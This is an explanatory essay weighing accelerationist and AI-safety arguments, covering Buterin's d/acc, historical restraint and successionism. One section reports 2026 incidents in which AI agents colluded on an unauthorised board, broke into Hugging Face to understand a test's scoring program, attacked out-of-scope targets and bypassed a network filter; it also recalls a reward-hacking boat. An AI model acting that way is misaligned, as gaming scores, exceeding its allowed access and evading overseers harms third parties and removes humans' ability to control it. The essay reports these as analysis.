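Clark uses the word "optimist" differently from Danaher. In his speech, Clark calls people technology pessimists if they think artificial general intelligence is impossible, and optimists if they expect that people can build it, perhaps soon. By that definition Yudkowsky is an optimist. Danaher's definition is about whether good will prevail over bad, so someone who expects very rapid progress in AI could be an optimist or a pessimist. Clark also says in the speech that he is optimistic about getting AI to work with people and for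 them, though "success isn't certain", and that he is "deeply afraid".

Clark, a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, has two reasons for his fear, both drawn from what he has seen. The first is a program that kept crashing its boat in a game to collect points, which he and Dario Amodei described in a 2016 OpenAI post. He says there is no difference between that boat and a language model trained to be helpful, since developers can specify neither goal exactly. This comparison is too quick, because a modern model's training rewards far more than a game score. His second reason is that AI systems had begun writing parts of the tools that train their successors. He asks only that companies listen to the public and publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving systems, none of which would stop a laboratory from training its next model.

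### One dial for all progress

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, admires Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, and was puzzled that they made what seemed to him very poor arguments against AI risk. In "The Dial of Progress" (2023) he suggested that they think of progress as a single dial that sets whether people build houses, reactors and AI without asking permission or build none of them. On this view, even a careful argument for caution about AI holds back everything else too, so the right response is to cheer for progress whether or not each point holds up.

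He found evidence for this in an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to catch Covid-19 under controlled isolation. Cowen answered that in practice this would mean letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

Mowshowitz thinks the fear is partly fair. During the pandemic, most people ended up arguing for either more restrictions or fewer, and he believes something like the dial exists. If he could, he would turn it up as far as it goes in practice, even though that would also speed up AI. He expects a richer and more hopeful society to make better decisions about AI, because people would have something to protect and wouldn't feel that AI was their only chance.

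He still thinks it is a mistake to argue as if only the dial mattered. Pandemic rules became more sensible about masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings, and he credits the people who kept insisting on the details. Preventing extinction would also depend on getting details right, which is impossible if both sides treat every argument as a weapon. He proposed a trade in which safety advocates would campaign harder for housing, energy and medical progress, while accelerationists would put more effort into those causes too and stay silent about extinction risk rather than ridicule it.

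This is a theory about other people's motives, and one of his readers thought ordinary wishful thinking was a likelier explanation. Another pointed out that most people want rules for superweapons and don't count superweapons as progress. Countries also restrict different technologies. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power but bans growing genetically modified crops, while the United States grows them on a vast scale but went decades with hardly any new reactors.

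A third reader made a better argument against the exception than any in Andreessen's essay. He thought progress outside AI was largely a lost cause, because speeding it up takes a great deal of cooperation, whereas one person in a basement can still improve software. He argued that a rule against powerful AI would block the one field still moving, at a time when falling birth rates are leaving fewer workers to support the old. If he is right about stagnation, caution about AI does more harm than it seems to, which would be a reason to accept more risk, though it wouldn't make the risk any smaller.

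### Have societies held technologies back before?

Accelerationists often say nobody can stop a useful technology. *We can prevent progress* asks whether people who say this think funding, costs and regulation make no difference, and whether they also believe nobody can speed technology up, which few accelerationists could accept.

Grace argues that holding back a technology is ordinary and that choosing between technologies isn't Luddism. She writes that if you think an AI would destroy the world, leaving it out of your utopia is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering.

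Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The rule came from safety concerns after doctors reported in 1969 that three of 21 children who had received an experimental vaccine later developed definite or probable rheumatic fever. The agency declared strep ingredients unsafe in 1979 and withdrew the rule in 2005. "Banned" is a little strong, since American researchers published a trial of a newer vaccine in 2004, before the rule was withdrawn. The rule also can't explain the whole delay, because no vaccine had reached the market twenty years after its repeal. Strep A is hard to vaccinate against, and most of the people it kills live in poor countries.

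In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which joined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The field didn't suffer much, since scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978. Safety advocates like this precedent best, and it does show that researchers can stop briefly and start again. But the scientists who agreed to wait a few months were a fairly small group, mostly on public grants, and they didn't have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

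Grace's institute, AI Impacts, later studied other cases. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, introduces studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which some people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from. The institute's *Resisted technological temptations* gives very rough estimates of the losses. Going without challenge trials during Covid-19 meant losing one to ten trillion dollars and between 100,000 and a million lives. Countries that turned away from nuclear power lose one to ten billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

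These cases show that societies can resist strong incentives, but they are uncomfortable precedents because safety advocates regret many of the restraints. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, campaign for nuclear energy and challenge trials.

Grace also answers the objection that restraint is useless if a rival goes ahead. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building takes one unit of resources, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Both should build, whatever the other does. She then supposes that any building has a 50% chance of destroying ten units for each player. Your average results become:

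| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Now you should do whatever your rival does. If you change the 50% risk in Grace's model, that still holds between 45% and 90%, but you should always build below 45% and never build above 90%. Grace says the numbers are made up, and in reality extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If it is ten times worse, the lower limit falls to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. So over a wide range of risks, an agreement to hold back would serve both sides, and neither would gain by breaking it. The accelerationists are still right that holding back alone while the other side builds would be a losing move.

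### The record of false alarms

Accelerationists reply that people called every feared technology an exception. Andreessen's June essay cites Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of bicycles, novels, radio and the telephone. Reading them should make anyone more suspicious of their own alarm. AI has prompted similar alarm before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

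An archive of mistaken fears leaves out fears that proved correct. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did for decades. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and they were right. Andreessen concedes in the same essay that a panic can start from a legitimate concern.

Earlier warnings of human extinction are a closer comparison than fears about bicycles. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth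 for billions of years. Scientists could explain exactly why both fears were wrong, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons, but it released fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

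Any civilisation that looks back on its extinction alarms will find that all of them were false, because a correct one would have left nobody to look back. The record of false alarms therefore can't show whether past risks were tiny or people were lucky to survive them. This doesn't help safety advocates much, though. It removes a reason to be confident about AI but doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and the same argument could defend any prediction of extinction. So the case for an exception has to rest on technical arguments about AI.

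### Do precautions spread?

Another reply is that an exception for one technology never stays limited to it. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* compares regulation to a spider's web waiting for new scientists and entrepreneurs, and blames it for stagnation in nuclear power, drug discovery and fast transport. It says the mRNA vaccines would have stalled too without Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated their development.

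Good evidence supports this worry. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects, had results that nobody who voted for it planned. Fifty years later, the average full statement ran to more than 600 pages and took about four and a half years, and the requirement applied to wind farms and railways as well as oil wells.

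The US government turned the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA research into guidelines in 1976 and soon began to loosen them, as experiments failed to produce the dangerous organisms people had feared. The guidelines weren't a statute, and scientists could revise them as they learned. A precaution about AI is more likely to stay narrow if it applies only above a clear threshold and expires unless lawmakers renew it.

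Safety advocates can accidentally widen their exception to cover other technologies when they team up with people who oppose AI because it takes jobs, copies artists' work or spreads false news. Those may be real harms, but many earlier technologies caused them too, and the same objections would have stopped the printing press. An advocate who relies on these harms can no longer say that the argument applies to AI alone.

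### Is the danger only speculative?

One of Patel's readers compared AI regulation to restricting lasers in case somebody builds one that "eats through the earth's core". He wrote that nuclear bombs exist and viruses demonstrably spread, but that an AI escaping control was science fiction, which was a reasonable view in 2023.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of hacking ability (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working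 in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Other cases followed that summer. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, described a simulation in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's newest model with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs,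 the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

These incidents settle one part of the argument by showing that AI systems sometimes pursue a result by means their developers never wanted, in large numbers and against real organisations. The boat from 2016 only circled a lagoon for points, but these agents broke into a company. Anyone who agrees with Andreessen that AI has no goals now has to explain why hundreds of agents worked together to understand a scoring program.

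These incidents don't show that AI is about to take over. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be during a task like booking flights. People also made mistakes setting up Anthropic's tests. There is no sign that any of the agents wanted to harm humanity, and nobody died. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% comes from comparing only two models with the safeguards off.

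Accelerationists can fairly say that trial and error worked, because Hugging Face noticed the attack, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI published a report and paused some of its training. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). By then the heads of several companies were calling for a slower pace.

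The incidents fit Christiano's expectation that developers will get useful warnings before anything irreversible happens. They also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that each more capable system will get around precautions that contained the last one. The two views make different predictions about future breaches. If developers are learning fast enough, they should become rarer as models improve.

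## Can some technologies be sped up and others held back?

People who defend an AI exception want to treat one technology differently from the rest. Some techno-optimists think more broadly about the order in which technologies should arrive. They believe people can speed up technologies that protect us and hold back, or at least stop hurrying, those that endanger us. If they are right, nobody has to be for or against speed in general.

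### From Bostrom to progress studies

In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development". Like most accelerationists, he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential. But he argued that people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. In biology, this meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

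Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point and that it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. He thought surveillance was useful against many risks too. Many people who now accept his principle that order matters would want to delay both, so accepting the principle doesn't settle which technologies should come first.

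In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, worked the idea out in more detail and described three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. The first can make the second safer, protect people against it, or replace it, as solar panels can replace coal.

Jason Crawford reached a similar position through progress studies. In a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review he called himself a "solutionist", someone who admits that problems are real, including those technology creates, and expects people to solve them by working on them. One of his models is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of fertiliser for its wheat and told chemists to find a way to make more. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did so within fifteen years.

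In a later essay, Crawford argued that safety is part of progress, like speed or low cost. A car that protects its passengers in a crash is a better car. On this view, an engineer who makes AI safer is advancing the technology, and anyone who calls her a "decel" misunderstands what progress is. The history of cars, aircraft and medicine supports him, but safety in those fields mostly came after accidents, and he accepts that people need to get better at acting beforehand. His own example, the Haber-Bosch process, also did harm, because Germany used it to make explosives in the First World War.

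### Buterin's fork in the road

The best-known modern version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto on 27 November, six weeks after it appeared. It includes three versions of an internet cartoon about a traveller on a road. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing the traveller and a bright castle lies ahead, so he should run. In the anti-technology version, the bright castle is behind him and a dark one is ahead, so he should stop. In Buterin's own version, the bear is behind him and the road ahead forks, with one branch leading to the bright castle and the other to the dark one.

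The bear stands for the harm of staying put, which Buterin takes as seriously as Andreessen does. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, on which the overall rise dwarfs the dips from both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He thinks American drug regulators are far too conservative, and mocks a medical ethics in which 20 deaths in an experiment are a tragedy but 200,000 deaths from delayed treatment are "a statistic". He writes that arguments for slowing technology make him uneasy, and that he makes his own exceptions "with a heavy heart".

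Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about why things got better. London's air was filthy in the nineteenth century and is much cleaner now, the ozone layer is recovering, and solar power has become cheap. Buterin agrees that later technology often fixes what earlier technology broke, but he says it happened in these cases because people campaigned, signed treaties and paid for research, not because of a "techno-capital machine".

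Like other defenders of the exception, Buterin treats AI as a possible successor species, and in 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10%. But he is nearly as afraid of what people might do with AI that obeys them. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", meaning that distance and limited attention have always left places a bad government can't reach. AI could let a government watch those places too. Dictators have also needed soldiers willing to fight, and robot armies would remove that check.

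This makes him distrust the usual remedies. Ten days before he posted the essay, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman without properly explaining why, and Buterin saw a board of five unaccountable people as a poor model for governing the world's most powerful technology. He had also run online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to state-run money, so they were always likely to vote against central control (Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

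Many accelerationists would prevent a monopoly by having many AIs compete. Buterin doubts that the competitors would stay level, and explained why on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both double in ability every year, the lead stays at 10%. But if each AI improves itself, so that its growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, then by the time the weaker one reaches 10 times its starting ability, the stronger one has reached 100 times its own.

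### What the "d" stands for

Buterin called his alternative d/acc, a play on e/acc. The "d" stands for several things at once:

- **Defensive:** build technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them.
- **Decentralised:** don't rely on a central authority to do the protecting.
- **Democratic:** leave people able to govern themselves, and build tools that help them agree.
- **Differential:** choose which technologies to speed up, because they are not equally good.

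These fit together because Buterin thinks free societies do best where attack is difficult. His examples are Switzerland, which is mountainous and gives its cantons a lot of power, and the open Eurasian steppe, which produced conquerors. If attack is easy, frightened people look for a strong protector, who may never give up power. Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and plenty of mountainous countries have had dictators. Thiel makes the narrower point, that people accept more control when they feel less safe, in his argument about the Antichrist.

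In a follow-up, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the idea by describing what happens when someone drops part of it:

| What someone drops | What is left | Buterin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | e/acc with many centres of power | Catastrophe stays possible, and so does a takeover by a "protector" |
| Decentralisation | Safety through central control | The centre can itself be the source of danger |
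| Acceleration | Slower technology or degrowth | Delay does great harm, and whoever cheats gets ahead |

He doesn't say that restraint always fails, and he gives nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. He thinks it can't work forever.

### Clean air as a test case

Indoor air filtration is a clear example of a defensive technology against pandemics. People with an airborne infection breathe out particles that stay in the air, where others can inhale them. Filters remove the particles, and ultraviolet lamps can make the viruses in them harmless.

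On the podcast, Buterin imagined someone releasing a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each to 18 others. He thought good air filtration could remove a typical particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, which might cut infections per person from 18 to nine or fewer without anyone changing their behaviour.

Nine new infections per case would still be a disaster, because an outbreak shrinks only when each case leads to fewer than one more. But the fifth round of infections would contain about 59,000 people instead of 1.9 million, which gives everyone else more time. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a city in 2042 where 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket sensor detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak there, milder than the plague, fades away. If that 60% were perfectly protected, new infections would fall by about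 60%, from nine per case to 3.6. For the same behaviour to end the plague, filtration would have to cut new infections per case from 18 to below 2.5, or vaccines would have to make up the difference. For a virus like the original strain of Covid-19, which each person passed to about three others, halving transmission and then cutting it by 60% would be enough to end the outbreak.

The evidence from real buildings is encouraging but limited. Italian researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms during the pandemic and found far lower infection rates in the few hundred with mechanical ventilation, although schools that install ventilation may differ in other ways. A small randomised trial in Australian care homes found fewer respiratory infections among residents with air filters in their rooms, but the difference could have been due to chance. Removing particles within a minute would also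 require about 60 air changes an hour, about 12 times the minimum of five that American health officials recommend.

Filters count as defensive because an attacker gains almost nothing from them. They work on both natural and engineered viruses, before anyone has identified the virus, and a school can install them without needing a government to identify an enemy. Buterin thinks a range of such measures would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money.

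### Who decides what counts as defensive?

Most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses, and few are as easy to classify as an air filter. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. Defining a technology as offensive if one group can use it to kill another doesn't help much, because a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin concedes that the line between offence and defence is unclear, but he compares defence to freedom, which people still find useful as an ideal even though they argue endlessly about it.

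One of Buterin's examples suggests a better test than asking what a tool is for, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more once both have it. If everyone had a perfect program for finding software bugs, attackers would try to use it to break in, but developers would use it to find and fix the bugs before releasing their code, leaving nothing to exploit. The answer can change over time, since a bug-finder helps attackers while old software remains unrepaired. The test also explains why Buterin is wary of military technology, since weapons that defend Ukraine one year can be used in a very different war the next.

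Accelerationists also have a practical worry, which Rob Wiblin raised when he interviewed Buterin for the podcast. Society already blocks most new things, he said, and officials would use d/acc to say that people should always be building something else. Buterin thought this was fair, but said safety advocates could make the opposite complaint, that accelerationists will call whatever they are already building defensive. He had seen this at Ethereum, where people responded to his essays with perhaps 10% new behaviour and 90% new descriptions of the old behaviour. Some people who use the d/acc label give their focus as "OFFENSE".

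Buterin's 2025 essay offers a partial answer: make people pay for the damage they cause. Under liability rules, nobody has to list offensive technologies in advance, because courts look at actual harm. Buterin would start by holding AI users liable, which would push developers to build tools that do what users intend, and would extend liability to companies with more money. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do something catastrophic, which would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to secure its computers. He admits that armies are mostly above the law. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so liability works best against smaller disasters.

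Nielsen thinks d/acc leaves open the question of who will pay for the defences, since safety is a public good that markets undersupply. He says the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In his manifesto, Andreessen celebrates the fact that 98% of an invention's value goes to people other than its maker, but this is also why too few companies make vaccines and air filters.

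Buterin's own funding for defences came from a large stock of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that he gave to an Indian Covid-19 charity in 2021. He expected it to raise $25 million at most, but it raised about $470 million, part of which now pays for open-source work on airborne disease. He has since proposed a more regular funding method, in which jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of others. His essay also prompted Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, to launch a programme for founders who build defensive technology.

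### Would the defences arrive in time?

Buterin says the objection he found most compelling came from AI safety advocates. They argue that there is time to filter the air and secure computers if strong AI is fifty years away, but that if it is three to five years away, speeding up good technologies isn't enough and somebody has to slow down AI.

In 2023 he said little about how to do this. By January 2025 he was prepared to support a "soft pause" if liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the signatories couldn't exempt a particular company or army. Home computers would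 be unaffected.

That design removes much of what accelerationists fear in a licensing agency. But it still creates a central switch. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI. It would also be temporary, since Buterin expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers within about five years. The delay would be worthwhile only if people used it to build defences.

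Many safety advocates doubt that any such defences would hold against a superhuman system. People had decades to work on smog and the ozone hole, but a hostile superintelligence might not allow that much time. Wiblin suggested that defence may have the advantage when machines attack other machines, because engineers can change the machine under attack, but that offence may have it when machines attack human bodies, because nobody can quickly repair a weakness in human biology. Buterin replied that people can put machines such as air filters or fraud-screening software between themselves and the threat, but acknowledged that something like advanced nanotechnology could get past them.

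In July 2025 Buterin extended this argument in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that can end with an AI killing nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He objected that the leading AI in the story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the best AI could cover the Earth in factories by 2030, he thought, the second-best could put sensors, lamps and filters in the world's buildings. His argument requires the second-best AI to be close behind and on humanity's side, but he had argued in the podcast that a small lead might grow very quickly.

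Nielsen's main worry, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that there may be "recipes for ruin", much like the "easy nukes" among Bostrom's black balls. If none exist, d/acc seems very sensible to him. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection may be never to discover them, and faster research of any kind makes that harder.

Buterin also wants people to use the extra time to become more like machines, first through AI tools that keep a person involved at every step, then through implants that connect brains to computers, and eventually perhaps by copying minds onto computers. Otherwise, he fears, even a kind superintelligence would keep humans as pets. Wiblin compared this to building an aircraft around a live bird, which would only slow the aircraft down. Buterin answered that flight is much easier to specify than intelligence, and that developers already build AI out of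 human writing. He conceded that competition might still favour minds that are less and less human.

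## Have accelerationists abandoned humanism?

Buterin wants people to avoid a future in which competition favours minds that are less and less human. Some AI enthusiasts would welcome that future, so AI safety advocates can accuse them of betrayal in turn. Techno-optimists promised that technology would make human life much better, and on this view the people who betrayed that promise are those who no longer care whether any humans are left to benefit.

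In this dispute, humanism is the view that human lives and choices matter in themselves, regardless of what they add to something larger, such as the amount of intelligence in the universe. A humanist can still want humans to change a great deal. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some successionists only want AI to take over the big decisions while humans live on. Others would accept a universe without humans, as long as the AIs that inherited it had worthwhile experiences.

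### What the founders of e/acc wrote

Critics usually start with a passage near the end of the e/acc *Notes*. Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. They add that parts of the movement, Verdon included, consider themselves "post-humanists". They think intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and they recommend working directly on technologies that would hasten the move.

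The passage doesn't call for anyone's death. Someone who hopes to copy their own mind onto a computer, as many transhumanists do, could agree with all of it, although Verdon and bayeslord contrast their view with transhumanism.

Verdon and bayeslord's standard of success is more worrying. They argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". By that standard, humans are valuable as long as they are a good way to produce intelligence. Verdon and bayeslord never explain what should happen to humans who no longer meet that standard.

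They also predict that people will look back on human-centred views much as we look back on geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But geocentrism was a mistaken claim about where things are, so astronomers could correct it by observation. Caring most about humans isn't that kind of claim, so no observation could refute it in the same way.

Their argument from evolution has a similar gap. They write that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". That is true, and we can be glad of it, but the Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread into their territory, leaving only a small share of some people's DNA. In this comparison, humans who build superintelligence are in the Neanderthals' position.

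Nick Land, whose picture of capitalism Verdon and bayeslord borrowed, was much blunter about where it would lead, writing in his 1994 essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Verdon and bayeslord don't repeat this, and their movement's promise of abundance for every living human contradicts it.

### People who welcome a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a friendly account of machines succeeding humans. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that machines would outgrow us, and he imagined how people might join them. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake. In *Robot* (1999) he accepted that machines might push humans out of existence. This alarmed him less than it did many people, because he thought of the machines as our children, "ourselves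 in more potent form", and believed we should bow out once we had nothing left to contribute.

Most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did, but hardly any would feel the same about children who planned to get rid of them. Comparing AI successors to children therefore makes succession sound gentler than some versions of it would be.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training programs through reward, said in 2023 that people should prepare for succession but not fear it. He gave Patel his reasons in an interview two years later:

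1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four, but two are weaker than they look. Countries can agree on one restriction without sharing a view of everything, and states that disagree about nearly everything have kept the number of nuclear powers to nine. The most intelligent people also rarely hold the most power, though the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far larger than any gap between people.

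Succession could be bad even if it is inevitable. Sutton asks people to feel proud of it, and suggests taking "the point of view of the universe". From there, he sees a great transition from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as animals, to things that intelligent beings design and understand. Today's AI is an odd example of the second kind, because developers train models instead of writing out their abilities, and often can't explain why a model does what it does.

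Sutton said it is our choice whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers who should horrify us. Patel answered that kinship offers little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. When Sutton said he was open to change because the world was "pretty bad", Patel pointed out that Russians who were tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what sort of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

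Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is an important concession to humanism, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument. If succession will happen whatever people want, their consent can't affect it. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, he still described AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and asked people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

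The most famous story about succession concerns Google co-founder Larry Page, and it comes mostly from Elon Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said Page answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

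Musk had an obvious interest in this version, because he was trying to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Max Tegmark, who witnessed an argument between Musk and Page, had already described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, including the accusation of speciesism. Tegmark wrote that Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That view is much more hopeful than indifference to extinction. Tegmark isn't neutral either, because Musk funded his institute's research programme, but in both accounts Page objected to putting humans first.

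### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, is a prominent public advocate of succession. He hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity and how to create a "worthy successor". By this he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of us.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, why wouldn't we let it? He thought it would be small-minded to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

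Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging with AI and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from one of the large AI companies said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

That remark is the best evidence for the safety advocates' charge because it comes from someone who helps build the technology. But it is a single anonymous remark at a gathering for people interested in the idea, and one of the speakers there, former congressman Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool.

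Faggella himself doesn't fit the charge very well. He told Wired in 2025 that his group would, if anything, favour slowing AI progress to make sure it was going in the right direction. Someone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to fear that a hurried race between companies will produce an unworthy one, so a person can be a successionist without being an accelerationist.

### Do minds matter, or only human minds?

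The successionists' best argument is that someone matters because of their mind, regardless of their species. Most people would care about the future of an adopted child who shared none of their genes. If they had instead built the child out of electronic parts, and it could love, suffer and be curious just as other children do, it would be hard to explain why its future mattered less. The word "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement, where the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. He argued that ignoring a creature's suffering because of its species is as arbitrary as ignoring a person's suffering because of their race.

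If AIs can have experiences like ours, they deserve moral consideration, and Musk would have been wrong to dismiss them because they run on silicon. Many AI safety advocates agree. But Singer wanted people to stop harming animals, and he didn't propose replacing chimpanzees with a species that would enjoy life more. To get from giving AIs moral consideration to replacing humans with them, a successionist needs a further premise, for example that we should maximize the total amount of good experience, no matter who has it.

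Some longtermists accept that premise, but it gives them little reason to replace humans. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, considers AIs that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. It compares giving these AIs everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% to humans. By the total standard, the split is 99.99% as good as giving the AIs everything. It would also be excellent for humans if advanced AI makes the economy enormously richer. Of the 10^13 stars in Bostrom's estimate for our supercluster, humans would keep a billion, or roughly one for every eight people now alive.

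Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects to the idea of value on a cosmic scale. Value is always value to someone, she argues, and "we're valuable to us". Her argument explains why humans needn't apologise for wanting to continue existing. It is less useful against an AI that wants the same resources, because the AI could say it is valuable to itself.

### What a successor might lack

The argument also assumes that the successor would have a mind worth caring about. Philosophers use "zombie" for something that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing. In the *Notes*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about intelligent zombies, because they think conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over them.

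They give no evidence for this. Evolution produced conscious animals, so consciousness may be useful in evolved brains, or may be a by-product of something useful. But engineers often get the same result another way. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat grandmasters, apparently without being conscious. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. If Verdon is wrong, the "light of consciousness" that he wants to carry to the stars would go out, which would be a catastrophe by his own values.

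A conscious successor might still care about nothing that we recognise as good. Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" that losing even one part of human values could ruin the rest. In his example, a mind that shared all our other values but never got bored might find its single best experience and repeat it forever.

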